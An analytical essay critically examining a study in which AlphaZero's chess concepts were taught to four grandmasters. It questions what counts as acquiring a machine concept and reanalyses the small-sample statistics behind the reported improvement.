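# Does improved expert performance show that a machine's concept was transferred?

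## What did the grandmaster study do, and what did it find?

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess far better than any person. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google, introduced it in late 2017. Earlier chess programs relied on rules of thumb that strong human players had helped to write. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and improved by playing against itself. Because it didn't learn from people, it is a good place to look for chess ideas that they have missed. Chess also suits the search because players have studied it for centuries and written down a great deal of what they know.

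In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, March 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, report that they extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a second set. All four did better on the second set. The researchers take this as evidence that people can learn what the machine had learned.

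### AlphaZero and what it might know

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move (the "policy") and an estimate of how the game will end (the "value"). The search, called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), explores many possible continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. AlphaZero normally plays the move that the search has visited most.

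AlphaZero trains by playing itself, at first more or less at random. After each batch of games, a training procedure adjusts the network so that its first guesses better match the search's conclusions and the games' results. The improved network makes the search better, which produces better training data. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the reigning computer champion.

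Strength alone doesn't show that a program has ideas worth learning, since it could simply calculate more than people can. But AlphaZero's record against Stockfish suggests that calculation doesn't fully explain its strength. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero*, an account for general readers, that it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match. AlphaZero examined about 60 thousand positions a second and Stockfish roughly 60 million. To win while examining a thousandth as many positions, AlphaZero has to be very good at choosing which ones to examine, and that ability comes from its network.

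Some of what the network has learned is familiar to chess players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined its activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way from a position to a move. They fitted simple formulas to test whether these carried information about ideas that players already use, such as whether a player is in check or which side is ahead in material (the total worth of the pieces). The activations carried information about many such ideas, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The fit was not perfect and did not always improve with training. For example, Stockfish's measure of material became harder to predict from the network's later layers late in training.

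Schut and colleagues picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, and they focus on the region that belongs to the machine alone. Their example is "move 37", which AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished him and the commentators. Schut and colleagues allow that a machine may be superhuman through computing power, through new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or through knowledge that people lack. They leave the first aside and call the other two together "superhuman knowledge". The label is broad enough that using a well-known idea where no human player would think of using it can qualify.

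The authors recruited champions rather than a larger group of ordinary experts because not everyone could be expected to learn chess knowledge that only machines have from examples. They borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone of tasks that a learner cannot yet manage alone but can manage with help. They suggest that this knowledge may lie in that zone for the very best players.

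### From the network to a chess puzzle

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and say that another player, human or machine, should be able to learn it and use it to solve problems. They represent each concept in AlphaZero as a concept vector, a direction in the network's activations. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is strong, as they acknowledge, but it has worked well in other networks.

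To find candidate vectors, the researchers gathered positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, rated 75 points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 60% against the weaker. For each position, they compared the search's preferred continuation with inferior ones. They looked for a direction along which the activations were consistently higher in the preferred continuation, or consistently lower if the point of the plan was to avoid something.

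This produced far more vectors than anyone could use, and many of them captured nothing general. The researchers first filtered them by teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished program on a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it then did better on the rest. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to see how much of the improvement would have come from any good teaching material. They report that this filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

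The researchers then filtered the remaining concepts for novelty. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in games between human grandmasters. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts it was applied to.

For each surviving concept, the researchers then looked for prototypes, which are positions whose best continuation, according to AlphaZero's search, fits the concept vector as the original example did. In one published prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened Black king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1, beginning a slow transfer of its pieces to the other side of the board. The researchers describe this as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept as "roughly dynamic piece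 maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

A prototype together with AlphaZero's move makes a puzzle, and the puzzles are all that the grandmasters ever saw of a concept.

### The experiment

The four participants rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Three of them worked on three concepts each and the fourth worked on four, for a total of thirteen, with no concept shared between players. The researchers gave each player different concepts because they could not tell beforehand which ones people would be able to learn. This let them test more concepts, but the result for each concept comes from only one person.

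In Phase 1, the baseline test, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. In Phase 2, the player studied the same puzzles along with the continuations that AlphaZero's search had preferred. Phase 3 tested the player on four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers randomly divided each concept's puzzles between Phases 1 and 3, so they did not pick an easier set for the final test. The players had a fixed amount of time and wrote free-form notes on their thinking as they worked.

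One of the Phase 1 puzzles shows how difficult they could be. The grandmaster, playing White, put a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero's move was bishop to g5, further along the same diagonal. Black can chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6, and it then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time draws the pawn forward, which loosens the cover around the Black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. To choose g5 for this reason, a player has to foresee the whole sequence and be willing to give up a queen for long-term gains.

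In phase 2, each player studied twelve or sixteen solved positions and had to work out what, if anything, connected them. Nobody explained the moves, and the players never saw labels showing which concept a puzzle belonged to or which puzzles went together. Schut and colleagues compare this method with the usual practice of training on puzzles that share a theme. The comparison is only partly fair, because a chess coach will generally name the theme. They preferred to show lines of moves from the machine's own search because this avoids the risk of explaining its concept wrongly in words.

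The study also had no comparison group. The teachability filter measured the machine student's progress against training on random AlphaZero positions, but no grandmaster studied such positions between the two tests.

Schut and colleagues write that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but four puzzles per concept in each of two tests make only 24 puzzles for three concepts and 32 for four. The higher figures appear to count the Phase 1 positions again when they returned in Phase 2. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's October 2023 preprint (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes four puzzles per concept at each stage, and three stages give 36 and 48. Each player met 24 or 32 different positions and learned from only half of them.

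### The scores

All four grandmasters solved more puzzles in Phase 3 than in Phase 1.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6% |

The gains in the last column are in percentage points. The fourth player's row seems to contain a small error. Seven out of 15 would be a gain of about nine points, but the printed gain is six, which matches seven out of 16. The study design also calls for 16 puzzles. Either way, the player solved one more puzzle than before.

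Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 (or 52) afterwards. Their success rate rose from a quarter to a little under half, which is a large change for people who have spent their lives on chess and had only a few hours with the material. But the increase is only eleven puzzles, and five of those came from the one player who had solved none at the start.

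Schut and colleagues also report results by concept. Performance rose on eight of the thirteen, stayed the same on three and fell on two. They describe the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, or eleven puzzles in total, as statistically significant. Because performance fell on two concepts, the eight that improved must have gained at least thirteen puzzles between them, so a typical success was one or two more correct answers out of four. For example, the grandmaster who studied the concept behind the bishop puzzle solved none of the four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of the four in Phase 3.

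The authors have published every prototype they used with the players. They have not released the individual answers, for privacy reasons, and AlphaZero's code and games remain proprietary. Other researchers can therefore judge how alike these puzzles are, but they cannot see which ones a given player got right or rerun the search that picked them.

### What the authors conclude

Schut and colleagues made more modest claims in 2025 than in 2023. In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, they wrote of extracting AlphaZero's hidden knowledge for human use, "Here, we show that this is possible". They said the grandmasters' improvement showed that top experts can learn the concepts, and they called the work a first milestone in using AI to advance human knowledge. They were describing the scores in the table above.

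By the time the PNAS article appeared, Schut and colleagues were calling the human study "preliminary". In the abstract, they say that the improvement suggests the concepts are "at the frontier of human understanding", and they call the result a proof of concept "despite the small scale". In the body of the article, they write that the grandmasters "may acquire the concepts" and that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. They also discuss confounders (other things that might have raised the scores), noting that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought some of them. They concede that part of the gain could come from players having learned to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but they doubt that this explains much, since players at this level look for such moves anyway.

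In the article's short statement for general readers, the authors write of machine knowledge that they "show that it can be transferred to human experts". This is a firmer claim than the one in their discussion of sample size. It seems fairest to hold them to the more careful version, which is that four people improved and that this may be because they learned the concepts.

Even the careful version leaves open why the players solved eleven more puzzles. They may have acquired AlphaZero's concepts and become able to use them in positions quite unlike the ones they had studied. They may instead have noticed a simpler regularity that produces AlphaZero's move in these puzzles but would fail elsewhere. Or they may have merely learned to distrust the natural-looking move, which would help on any puzzle from the same source, whatever the concept behind it. Luck may also have played a part, since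 each test had only a dozen or so puzzles. Several of these explanations could be true together, and we can't tell them apart from the number of correct answers. It is also unclear what acquiring one of AlphaZero's concepts would mean, since the concept is a direction in a network's activations and has no agreed description in words.

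## What would count as acquiring the network's concept?

People can mean different things when they say that a grandmaster has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts. They may mean only that the player now picks AlphaZero's move more often, or they may be making the much stronger claim that the player has come to see chess positions as the network does. Other claims lie in between, and several of them predict the same result on the test the grandmasters took.

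### Five claims and their predictions

The weakest claim is that the player agrees with AlphaZero more often than before. This describes a score without explaining it, so we can't infer from it how the player would do on other positions.

A **general gain** is an improvement that would appear on any AlphaZero puzzle, whatever concept the player had studied. For example, a player might learn to take quiet moves more seriously.

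A **narrow heuristic** is a simple rule that yields the right move on the test puzzles but fails elsewhere in the concept's range. In the bishop puzzle described earlier, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that loosens the cover around the Black king. A player might learn the rule "put the bishop where a pawn can chase it" from this puzzle. That rule would work on similar puzzles, but a player following it would also move the bishop to g5 when the pawn's advance does Black no harm, wasting a move.

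**Functional acquisition** means being able to apply a concept when it holds and not otherwise. A player who has acquired the concept in this sense would provoke the pawn's advance only when that advance matters. The player could judge this by calculation, by a verbal rule or by feel.

**Representational acquisition** means that a player comes to organise positions mentally the way the network organises them in its activations. Positions that the network groups together would seem similar to the player, even if they looked quite different on the board.

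We need three kinds of position to tell these claims apart: puzzles from the studied concept that the player did not see while studying, puzzles from other concepts, and positions that resemble the studied puzzles but in which the idea fails.

| Claim | Held-out puzzles | Other concepts' puzzles | Positions where the idea fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with AlphaZero more often | Higher score, by definition | No prediction | No prediction |
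| General gain | Higher score | Equally large improvement | Depends on the habit; a player who distrusts natural moves may reject a good one |
| Narrow heuristic | Higher score if the puzzles resemble those studied | Little or no improvement | Player tries the idea anyway |
| Functional acquisition | Higher score, even on puzzles that look unfamiliar | Smaller improvement | Player holds back |
| Representational acquisition | Normally the same as functional acquisition | Normally the same | Normally the same |

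Learning one concept can also help with puzzles for other concepts. Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student in their teachability filter. It did better after training on one concept's prototypes than after training on random positions, even on random test positions. So some improvement on other concepts' puzzles is compatible with having learned the concept, but an improvement as large as on the concept's own puzzles would point to a general gain.

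Positions where the idea fails are the most informative, and the study included none designed for this. Every puzzle was a prototype whose solution expressed one of the concepts. Mixing several concepts in one test gave some protection against a player who used the same idea everywhere, but no puzzle required a player to recognize that the idea would not work in a tempting position. Comparing neural networks raises a similar problem. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that two networks that agree on one set of inputs may still differ in general, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal the differences.

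### Does the definition settle the question?

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge." "Knowledge" means information that someone can use to solve a task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, a person who grasps the concept of a beak can identify beaks in birds. They acknowledge that researchers could make this definition measurable in many ways. They choose to transfer the concept to another person or program and show that this helps the learner with a task. They use this approach first to filter concepts with the machine student and then to test the grandmasters.

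This measure could be criticized as circular. It is described in terms of both transfer and help, but the experiment tested only for help. If "transfer" just means that the learner improves on the task, then any grandmaster who improved has received the concept by definition, even if they learned only a general habit or a narrow heuristic. The experiment could still have failed, since the grandmasters might not have improved. But saying that those who improved had learned the concept would add no information.

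Being able to identify beaks doesn't show that someone has grasped the concept of a beak, even though grasping it would let them do so. A child who has seen only ducks and blackbirds might look for something yellow on the face. The child would correctly identify the beaks of more ducks and blackbirds but miss a crow's, which is black.

A good reply to this objection is that scientists often define things by what they can measure, which is legitimate when they care about usefulness. A driving examiner, for example, judges how candidates drive, not how they represent the road in their minds. If the aim is to make experts better at their work, a grandmaster who reliably finds stronger moves has gained what matters, and it would be pedantic not to call that learning.

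I think this reply succeeds as a defence of functional acquisition, but it doesn't defend treating a score on four puzzles as enough.

A test of a useful chess concept has to include a wide enough range of positions to distinguish a player who can use the idea from one who has a rule that happens to fit, just as a driving test includes junctions where the right thing to do is stop. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues hope for more than better scores. They want to pass on the rationale behind a machine's medical decisions so that doctors can use their own ability to generalise.

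Some of their language also implies more than usefulness. In the PNAS article, they ask whether they can "expand the human representational space". In the preprint, they explain that they use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably because the first gives rise to the second. This is harmless as shorthand, but it makes it easy to infer representational acquisition from functional acquisition without noticing that the former needs separate evidence. Even with the machine student, whose activations they could inspect, the filter measured learning by how often the student chose the same move as its teacher.

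### Why the right moves don't reveal the representation

A grandmaster who passed every test in the table might still not represent chess as AlphaZero does. The psychologist John Anderson gave a general reason for this in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), which took up a dispute about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as abstract statements about what is where. Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute, because the result of any experiment depends on both the form of representation and the mental processes that use it.

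The argument treats thinking as three stages. An encoding process E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. A process T transforms that representation into another one, and a decoding process D turns the result into a response. The response to S is therefore D(T(E(S))).

Now take a second format for representations, with a rule f that translates each representation in the first format into its own counterpart in the second. The reverse rule, f⁻¹, translates back. We can then describe a second mind that works entirely in the new format:

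- E′(S) = f(E(S))
- T′(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
- D′(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

When we run the three stages in order, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so D′(T′(E′(S))) equals D(T(E(S))). The two minds respond identically to every stimulus. If their stages also take the same time, they have the same reaction times.

Anderson's example is deciding whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image. One model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. The other stores a description of the letter's lines and changes the stated angle in small steps. Both give the same answers and take longer when the letter is tilted further. Similarly, one chess grandmaster might picture a bishop's diagonal while another thinks of a list of weak squares. They could choose the same moves, and neither's internal representation would need to resemble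 AlphaZero's.

The argument requires the translation to preserve distinctions. If a player's way of thinking treats two positions that need different moves as the same, no later process can separate them, and the player will get at least one of them wrong. Behaviour can therefore expose a representation that is too coarse, which is why positions where the idea fails would be a good test for a narrow heuristic. But behaviour can't show which representation a player is using when several are fine-grained enough for the task.

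Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions he drew from it, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Anderson had already granted that one model may have to be much more complicated or inefficient than another to produce the same behaviour, and that these differences could help show whether people use more than one kind of representation. So when a grandmaster works against the clock, the pattern of quick answers, slow answers and mistakes might provide some evidence about representation, while the number of correct moves provides very little.

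The same problem arises in neural networks, whose internals researchers can inspect. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied simple networks that multiply an input by a matrix W₁ to get hidden activations, then multiply those by a second matrix W₂ to get an output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the activations but leaves the output unchanged. This is Anderson's construction with Q as f. The researchers even found a solution to one task whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant when plotted.

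They also showed that the same representations can support different functions. So a player could learn to group positions as AlphaZero does and still choose different moves, which is why the last row of the table includes the word "normally". Another of their findings is more encouraging for representational acquisition. Networks that had to keep working when noise disturbed their weights had far less freedom in how they represented the task, and their representations had to reflect its structure. If brains are under similar pressure, good players and good networks might end up with similar representations. Someone would have to measure this separately, because the puzzle scores aren't evidence for or against it.

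### What philosophers would ask of a grandmaster

Many philosophers deny that having a concept requires any particular representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views, on which concepts are mental representations (the usual assumption in cognitive science), abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words.

On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. A grandmaster with AlphaZero's concept would have to tell positions that call for the plan from those that only seem to, and to infer, for example, whether the plan still works if Black's pawn is already on h6 or if the players have exchanged queens. Having these abilities is close to functional acquisition. The study tested only whether grandmasters could find the move when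 the plan was right.

Critics of the ability view say that the best explanation of an ability will often involve underlying representations. This matters in practice because it is hard to predict whether a grandmaster's success will carry over to unfamiliar positions if we don't know what produces it.

Christopher Peacocke, who treats concepts as abstract objects, offers a more exacting account in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). Ludwig (1994) explains in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* that Peacocke identifies each concept by its "possession condition", a statement of what a thinker must be like to have it. For example, to have the concept "and" expresses, a thinker must find it compelling to move from "p" and "q" to "p and q", and from "p and q" to either part. They must also find these steps compelling because of their form, without having derived them from something else.

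The requirement about reasons makes this account demanding. A grandmaster who plays the bishop to g5 because the machine seems to play odd moves often has the right answer for the wrong reason. But we can't just copy the condition for "and", because a chess player rightly checks a plan by calculation. Peacocke's treatment of "red" may be a better model, since it is based on a disposition to form certain beliefs about what one sees in suitable circumstances. By analogy, the grandmaster would need to be disposed to see a position as suited to the plan because of the features that make the plan work.

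Nobody has yet stated what those features are for AlphaZero's concepts. Saying that a player has the concept when they respond to whatever the concept vector picks out would not tell us what the features are. Jerry Fodor warned of a similar emptiness in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's book in the London Review of Books, noting that one could trivially define a concept as the one you possess when you possess it.

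Peacocke's account, however, doesn't require representational acquisition. He holds that the same concept can have different mental representations in different people, and presumably the same could be true of a person and a machine. He also allows that intellectual limitations may prevent human beings from ever acquiring some concepts. Whether any of AlphaZero's concepts are like that is an open question, and filtering them with a machine student can't answer it.

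### Learning a concept that has no name

Been Kim, who co-wrote the grandmaster study, later argued with Hewitt and Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people will need new words for machine concepts. Familiar words can mislead people about what a network has learned. For example, researchers called part of a network a "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether text was positive or negative, but what it tracked is probably not quite what people mean by sentiment.

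Hewitt and colleagues distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. They count a new word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful, for instance by getting a machine to do what they want. This standard is practical, much like the one in the grandmaster study. Hewitt and colleagues write that AlphaZero's concepts were "successfully taught" to the grandmasters, a stronger claim than the PNAS article's statement that the players "may acquire" them. But the grandmasters had no word for any of the concepts, and the study did not test whether they could communicate one.

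A later experiment shows that a word can be useful for controlling a model even when people don't understand why it works. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, gave a language model a new word and trained only that word's internal representation, until using the word to request an answer produced a single sentence. They then asked the model for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of the model's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

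No English speaker would expect "a lack answer" to mean a short one, so the researchers call "lack" a "machine-only synonym". A person could learn to use the word successfully without understanding why it works. By contrast, a chess player can make sense of "dynamic piece maneuvers", one of the phrases that Schut and colleagues use for AlphaZero's concepts, but the phrase might not pick out the same positions as the concept vector.

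Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, come closest to saying what learning a machine concept would involve. They propose that a language model should act as a tutor, tracking what a person knows and adapting its explanations. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that could discuss a concept with a player, answer questions and set puzzles suited to that player. They define a machine concept as a property whose value, for any input, depends on some function of the machine. To test whether a person has learned the concept, they would ask the person to predict the property's value for new inputs. In one of their examples, a player would look at a new chess position and predict whether "superhuman chess concept 23" applies.

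If researchers cannot look up the right answer, Kim and colleagues would use performance instead, such as whether a player's rating improves. They regard both tests as substitutes for evaluating a person's mental model directly, which they think nobody can do.

The grandmaster study relied on performance, but the prediction test seems possible for AlphaZero too. Schut and colleagues found their prototypes by checking which positions satisfied a concept's mathematical constraints. With access to AlphaZero, they could run the same check on new positions and ask players to predict the result. Some of the correct answers would be "no", so a player who saw the concept everywhere would do badly. Correct predictions would not be enough to show functional acquisition, since a player might recognise that the concept applies to a position and still fail to find the move.

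## Is the gain larger than chance would produce?

The grandmasters solved eleven more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions than before. Chance alone would not often produce a gain that large. But the evidence is much weaker than the statistics in the PNAS article suggest, which anyone can check from the published scores.

### Shuffling the answers

If studying made no difference, each grandmaster would have solved the same puzzles in either phase. The grandmasters gave 37 correct answers out of 103, and the number in each phase would then depend only on how the puzzles were randomly split.

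Imagine writing the answers on 103 cards, shuffling them, and dealing 52 to Phase 1 and 51 to Phase 3. On average, the Phase 1 pile would hold 18.7 correct answers. The real Phase 1 had 13. Fisher's exact test works out how often a shuffle would produce a split at least this uneven. The probability of dealing exactly k correct answers to Phase 1 is

P(k) = C(52, k) × C(51, 37 − k) / C(103, 37)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the probabilities for 13 or fewer gives 0.016. A two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely, which here means 25 or more correct answers in Phase 1. These add 0.008, for a total of 0.024. This total is the p-value. It means that if studying made no difference, about one shuffle in 40 would look this uneven. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the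 p-value is below 0.05.

The p-value depends on whether the fourth player attempted 15 or 16 puzzles in Phase 3. Schut (2025) gives this player's score as 44%, which fits 16, in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study. In that case, the players solved 24 of 52 puzzles in Phase 3, and the two-sided p-value rises to 0.040. Someone who thinks only an improvement was ever plausible could use the one-sided value of 0.020.

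The result is fragile. With 52 puzzles in each phase, one fewer correct answer in Phase 3 would have raised the two-sided p-value to 0.063, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Because the scoring involved some judgement, a single borderline decision could move the result across that threshold. According to Schut, the researchers marked an answer wrong if the player chose the right move but gave incorrect reasoning in the notes. This rule is sensible, and stricter than matching moves alone.

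The size of the gain is also very uncertain. The players' success rate rose by 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 39 points. The true gain could therefore be very large or too small to notice in practice.

### What the random split achieves

The puzzles varied in difficulty, but Schut and colleagues divided them between the phases at random, so easier puzzles were as likely to be in Phase 1 as in Phase 3.

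For a single concept, how the puzzles happen to be split can still matter a lot. Suppose a player can solve only two of a concept's eight puzzles, with or without study. There are 70 ways to divide the puzzles into two sets of four, and in 15 of them (21%) both solvable puzzles land in Phase 3. The player's score would then rise from zero to two out of four without the player having learned anything.

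The grandmaster who studied the concept behind the bishop puzzle had exactly these scores. Schut and colleagues cite them when they speculate that people can learn this concept, but the scores alone are weak support for that.

Much of this luck cancels out over thirteen concepts, and the p-value already accounts for the rest, so uneven difficulty is not an additional reason to doubt the overall result. Ideally, the test would shuffle the cards separately for each concept, as the researchers did with the puzzles, but that requires the scores for each concept, which they have not published. Shuffling separately for each player is possible and makes little difference, giving a p-value between 0.03 and 0.04, depending on whether the fourth player attempted 15 or 16 puzzles.

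### How many independent results are there?

Shuffling the cards accounts only for luck in the puzzles. But the answers came from only four players, each tested once before studying and once after. Schut reports that the players worked on the positions at home in their own time. The researchers asked each of them to spend two hours on Phase 1, one on Phase 2 and two on Phase 3.

A player who was tired during Phase 1 might have done worse on all twelve puzzles. Randomly assigning the puzzles doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't control when a player is tired. Answers on the same concept can also be correlated, because a player who spots an idea in one puzzle may recognise it in the next. Schut adds that different players saw some of the same puzzles, although their concepts differed. So the 52 answers in a phase carry less information than 52 independent answers would.

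A standard formula gives a sense of how much this could matter. If a player gives m answers in a phase, and things like tiredness create a correlation ρ between them, then n answers are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Each player gave about 13 answers per phase. With a correlation of 0.1, the 52 answers would be worth about 24, and the p-value for the overall gain would rise above 0.1. Nobody has measured this correlation, and it may be smaller than 0.1. But even a weak one could make the gain look unremarkable.

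Another approach is to test each player's gain separately. The p-values in this table come from Fisher's exact test, with 16 puzzles for the fourth player in Phase 3.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1.00 |

Only the first player's improvement stands out, and it is weaker evidence than it looks, because running four tests makes at least one low p-value more likely to occur by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the lowest p-value by four, which gives 0.15.

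All four players improved, which is more striking. But if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have moved in the same direction one time in eight, so a two-sided test that uses only the direction of change can't give a p-value below 0.125 with four players. A t-test, which also uses the sizes of the gains, gives a p-value of about 0.06, but it depends heavily on assumptions that can't be checked with so few numbers.

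Counting by concept gives a similar result, with scores rising on eight concepts, falling on two and staying the same on three. A sign test leaves out the ties and calculates how often ten fair coin tosses would give at least eight heads. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 56 do, so the probability is 0.055. Including equally uneven results in the other direction doubles it to 0.11. The test is not very sensitive, because it counts a gain of three puzzles the same as a gain of one. The result is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

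### Why did the lowest scorer gain most?

The player who solved nothing in Phase 1 gained the most, and the player with the highest Phase 1 score gained the least. Unusually low or high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and this regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for the pattern than the first player having had the most to learn.

A score on twelve puzzles depends partly on skill and partly on luck. Suppose all four players had a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle before studying. Each would solve three on average, but would often score one or two more or fewer. The Phase 1 scores are roughly compatible with this. A chi-square test of whether the players differed in their underlying success rates gives a p-value of about 0.12, so much of the spread may have been luck.

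On this assumption, the first player was unlucky to solve none and would on average have solved three puzzles in Phase 3 without learning anything, which accounts for three of the five puzzles this player gained. The fourth player was lucky to solve six out of sixteen and would on average have solved only four the second time without learning anything, so a real improvement of about three puzzles would appear as a gain of only one. The two players could have learned about the same amount and still had very different gains.

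However, regression to the mean doesn't explain the average gain. Bad luck in Phase 1 makes a later rise more likely, and good luck makes a later fall more likely. These effects balance out on average because the researchers recruited players by rating and reported results for all four, rather than testing many and keeping only those who did badly in Phase 1. The group as a whole could still have been unlucky in Phase 1, but Fisher's test accounts for this.

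Schut notes that the players' gains did not correlate with their ratings. There were only four players, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700, so we would not expect to see a correlation even if one existed. Still, the lack of correlation is consistent with the differences between their gains being mostly noise.

The overall result also depends heavily on the first player. The other three went from 13 to 19 correct out of 40, with a p-value of 0.25. Leaving out the largest gain will always weaken a result, so this isn't a fair test on its own, but it does show that the other three players' results are weak evidence by themselves.

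### The published standard error

In the PNAS article, Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary across repeats of the study. This average is about seven times its standard error. If it came from thirteen independent results, the p-value would be well below 0.0001, which would be very strong evidence that the gain is larger than chance would produce.

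But the standard error doesn't fit the other published numbers. Each puzzle is either solved or not, so the change in the number solved for each of the thirteen concepts must be a whole number, and the changes must add up to eleven.

The standard error is smallest when the thirteen changes are as close together as possible. With eight rises, three ties and two falls, the most even arrangement is:

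- five concepts gain two puzzles each
- three concepts gain one
- three concepts stay the same
- two concepts lose one

The total is 10 + 3 + 0 − 2 = 11, as it should be. The standard error then follows in four steps:

1. Square the changes and add them up: 5 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 25.
2. Subtract the part due to the average, 11² / 13 = 9.31, which leaves 15.69.
3. Divide by 12, one less than the number of concepts, and take the square root. This gives a standard deviation of 1.14 puzzles.
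4. Divide by the square root of 13. This gives a standard error of 0.32.

Any other arrangement that fits the published results gives a standard error at least this large. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 times its standard error, not seven times. The corresponding p-value is at least 0.02, similar to the result of Fisher's test.

The p-value could also be higher. If one concept gained four puzzles, another gained three and six gained one each, with the same ties and losses, the total would still be eleven, but the p-value would be just over 0.05. Whether the average gain is significant by this test therefore depends on the unpublished concept scores.

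The 0.12 can't be the ordinary standard error of thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern of gains and losses. Schut repeats the figures of 0.85 and 0.12 in the thesis. Neither the thesis nor the text of the article explains how the researchers calculated the standard error, so they may have used a different definition. They may instead have reported the square of the standard error by mistake, though this is only a guess. The square root of 0.12 is 0.35, which is just above the minimum and would give a p-value of about 0.03.

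Even with the correct standard error, the test treats the thirteen concepts as independent. They were split among four players, and the first player's three concepts account for five of the eleven puzzles gained. The researchers also chose these concepts from a larger set. Schut writes that they tested human participants on only 10% of the concepts they found. A low p-value would not show whether the players would have improved on the other 90%.

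### How large would a better study need to be?

All these tests compare the players' scores in Phase 3 with their scores in Phase 1, so they can't show whether the concepts caused the improvement. A general gain could produce the same scores and p-values. More players would make the average gain more certain, but separating a concept-specific gain from a general one would also require a comparison group, which the study lacked.

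The number of answers needed depends on the question. For the comparison between phases, a standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each phase:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates before and after studying. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 0.05, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the true rates were 25% and 47%, the study would need about 70 answers per phase. The grandmasters gave about 52, so the chance of detecting an improvement of this size was roughly two in three. The study was a little small for a simple before-and-after comparison.

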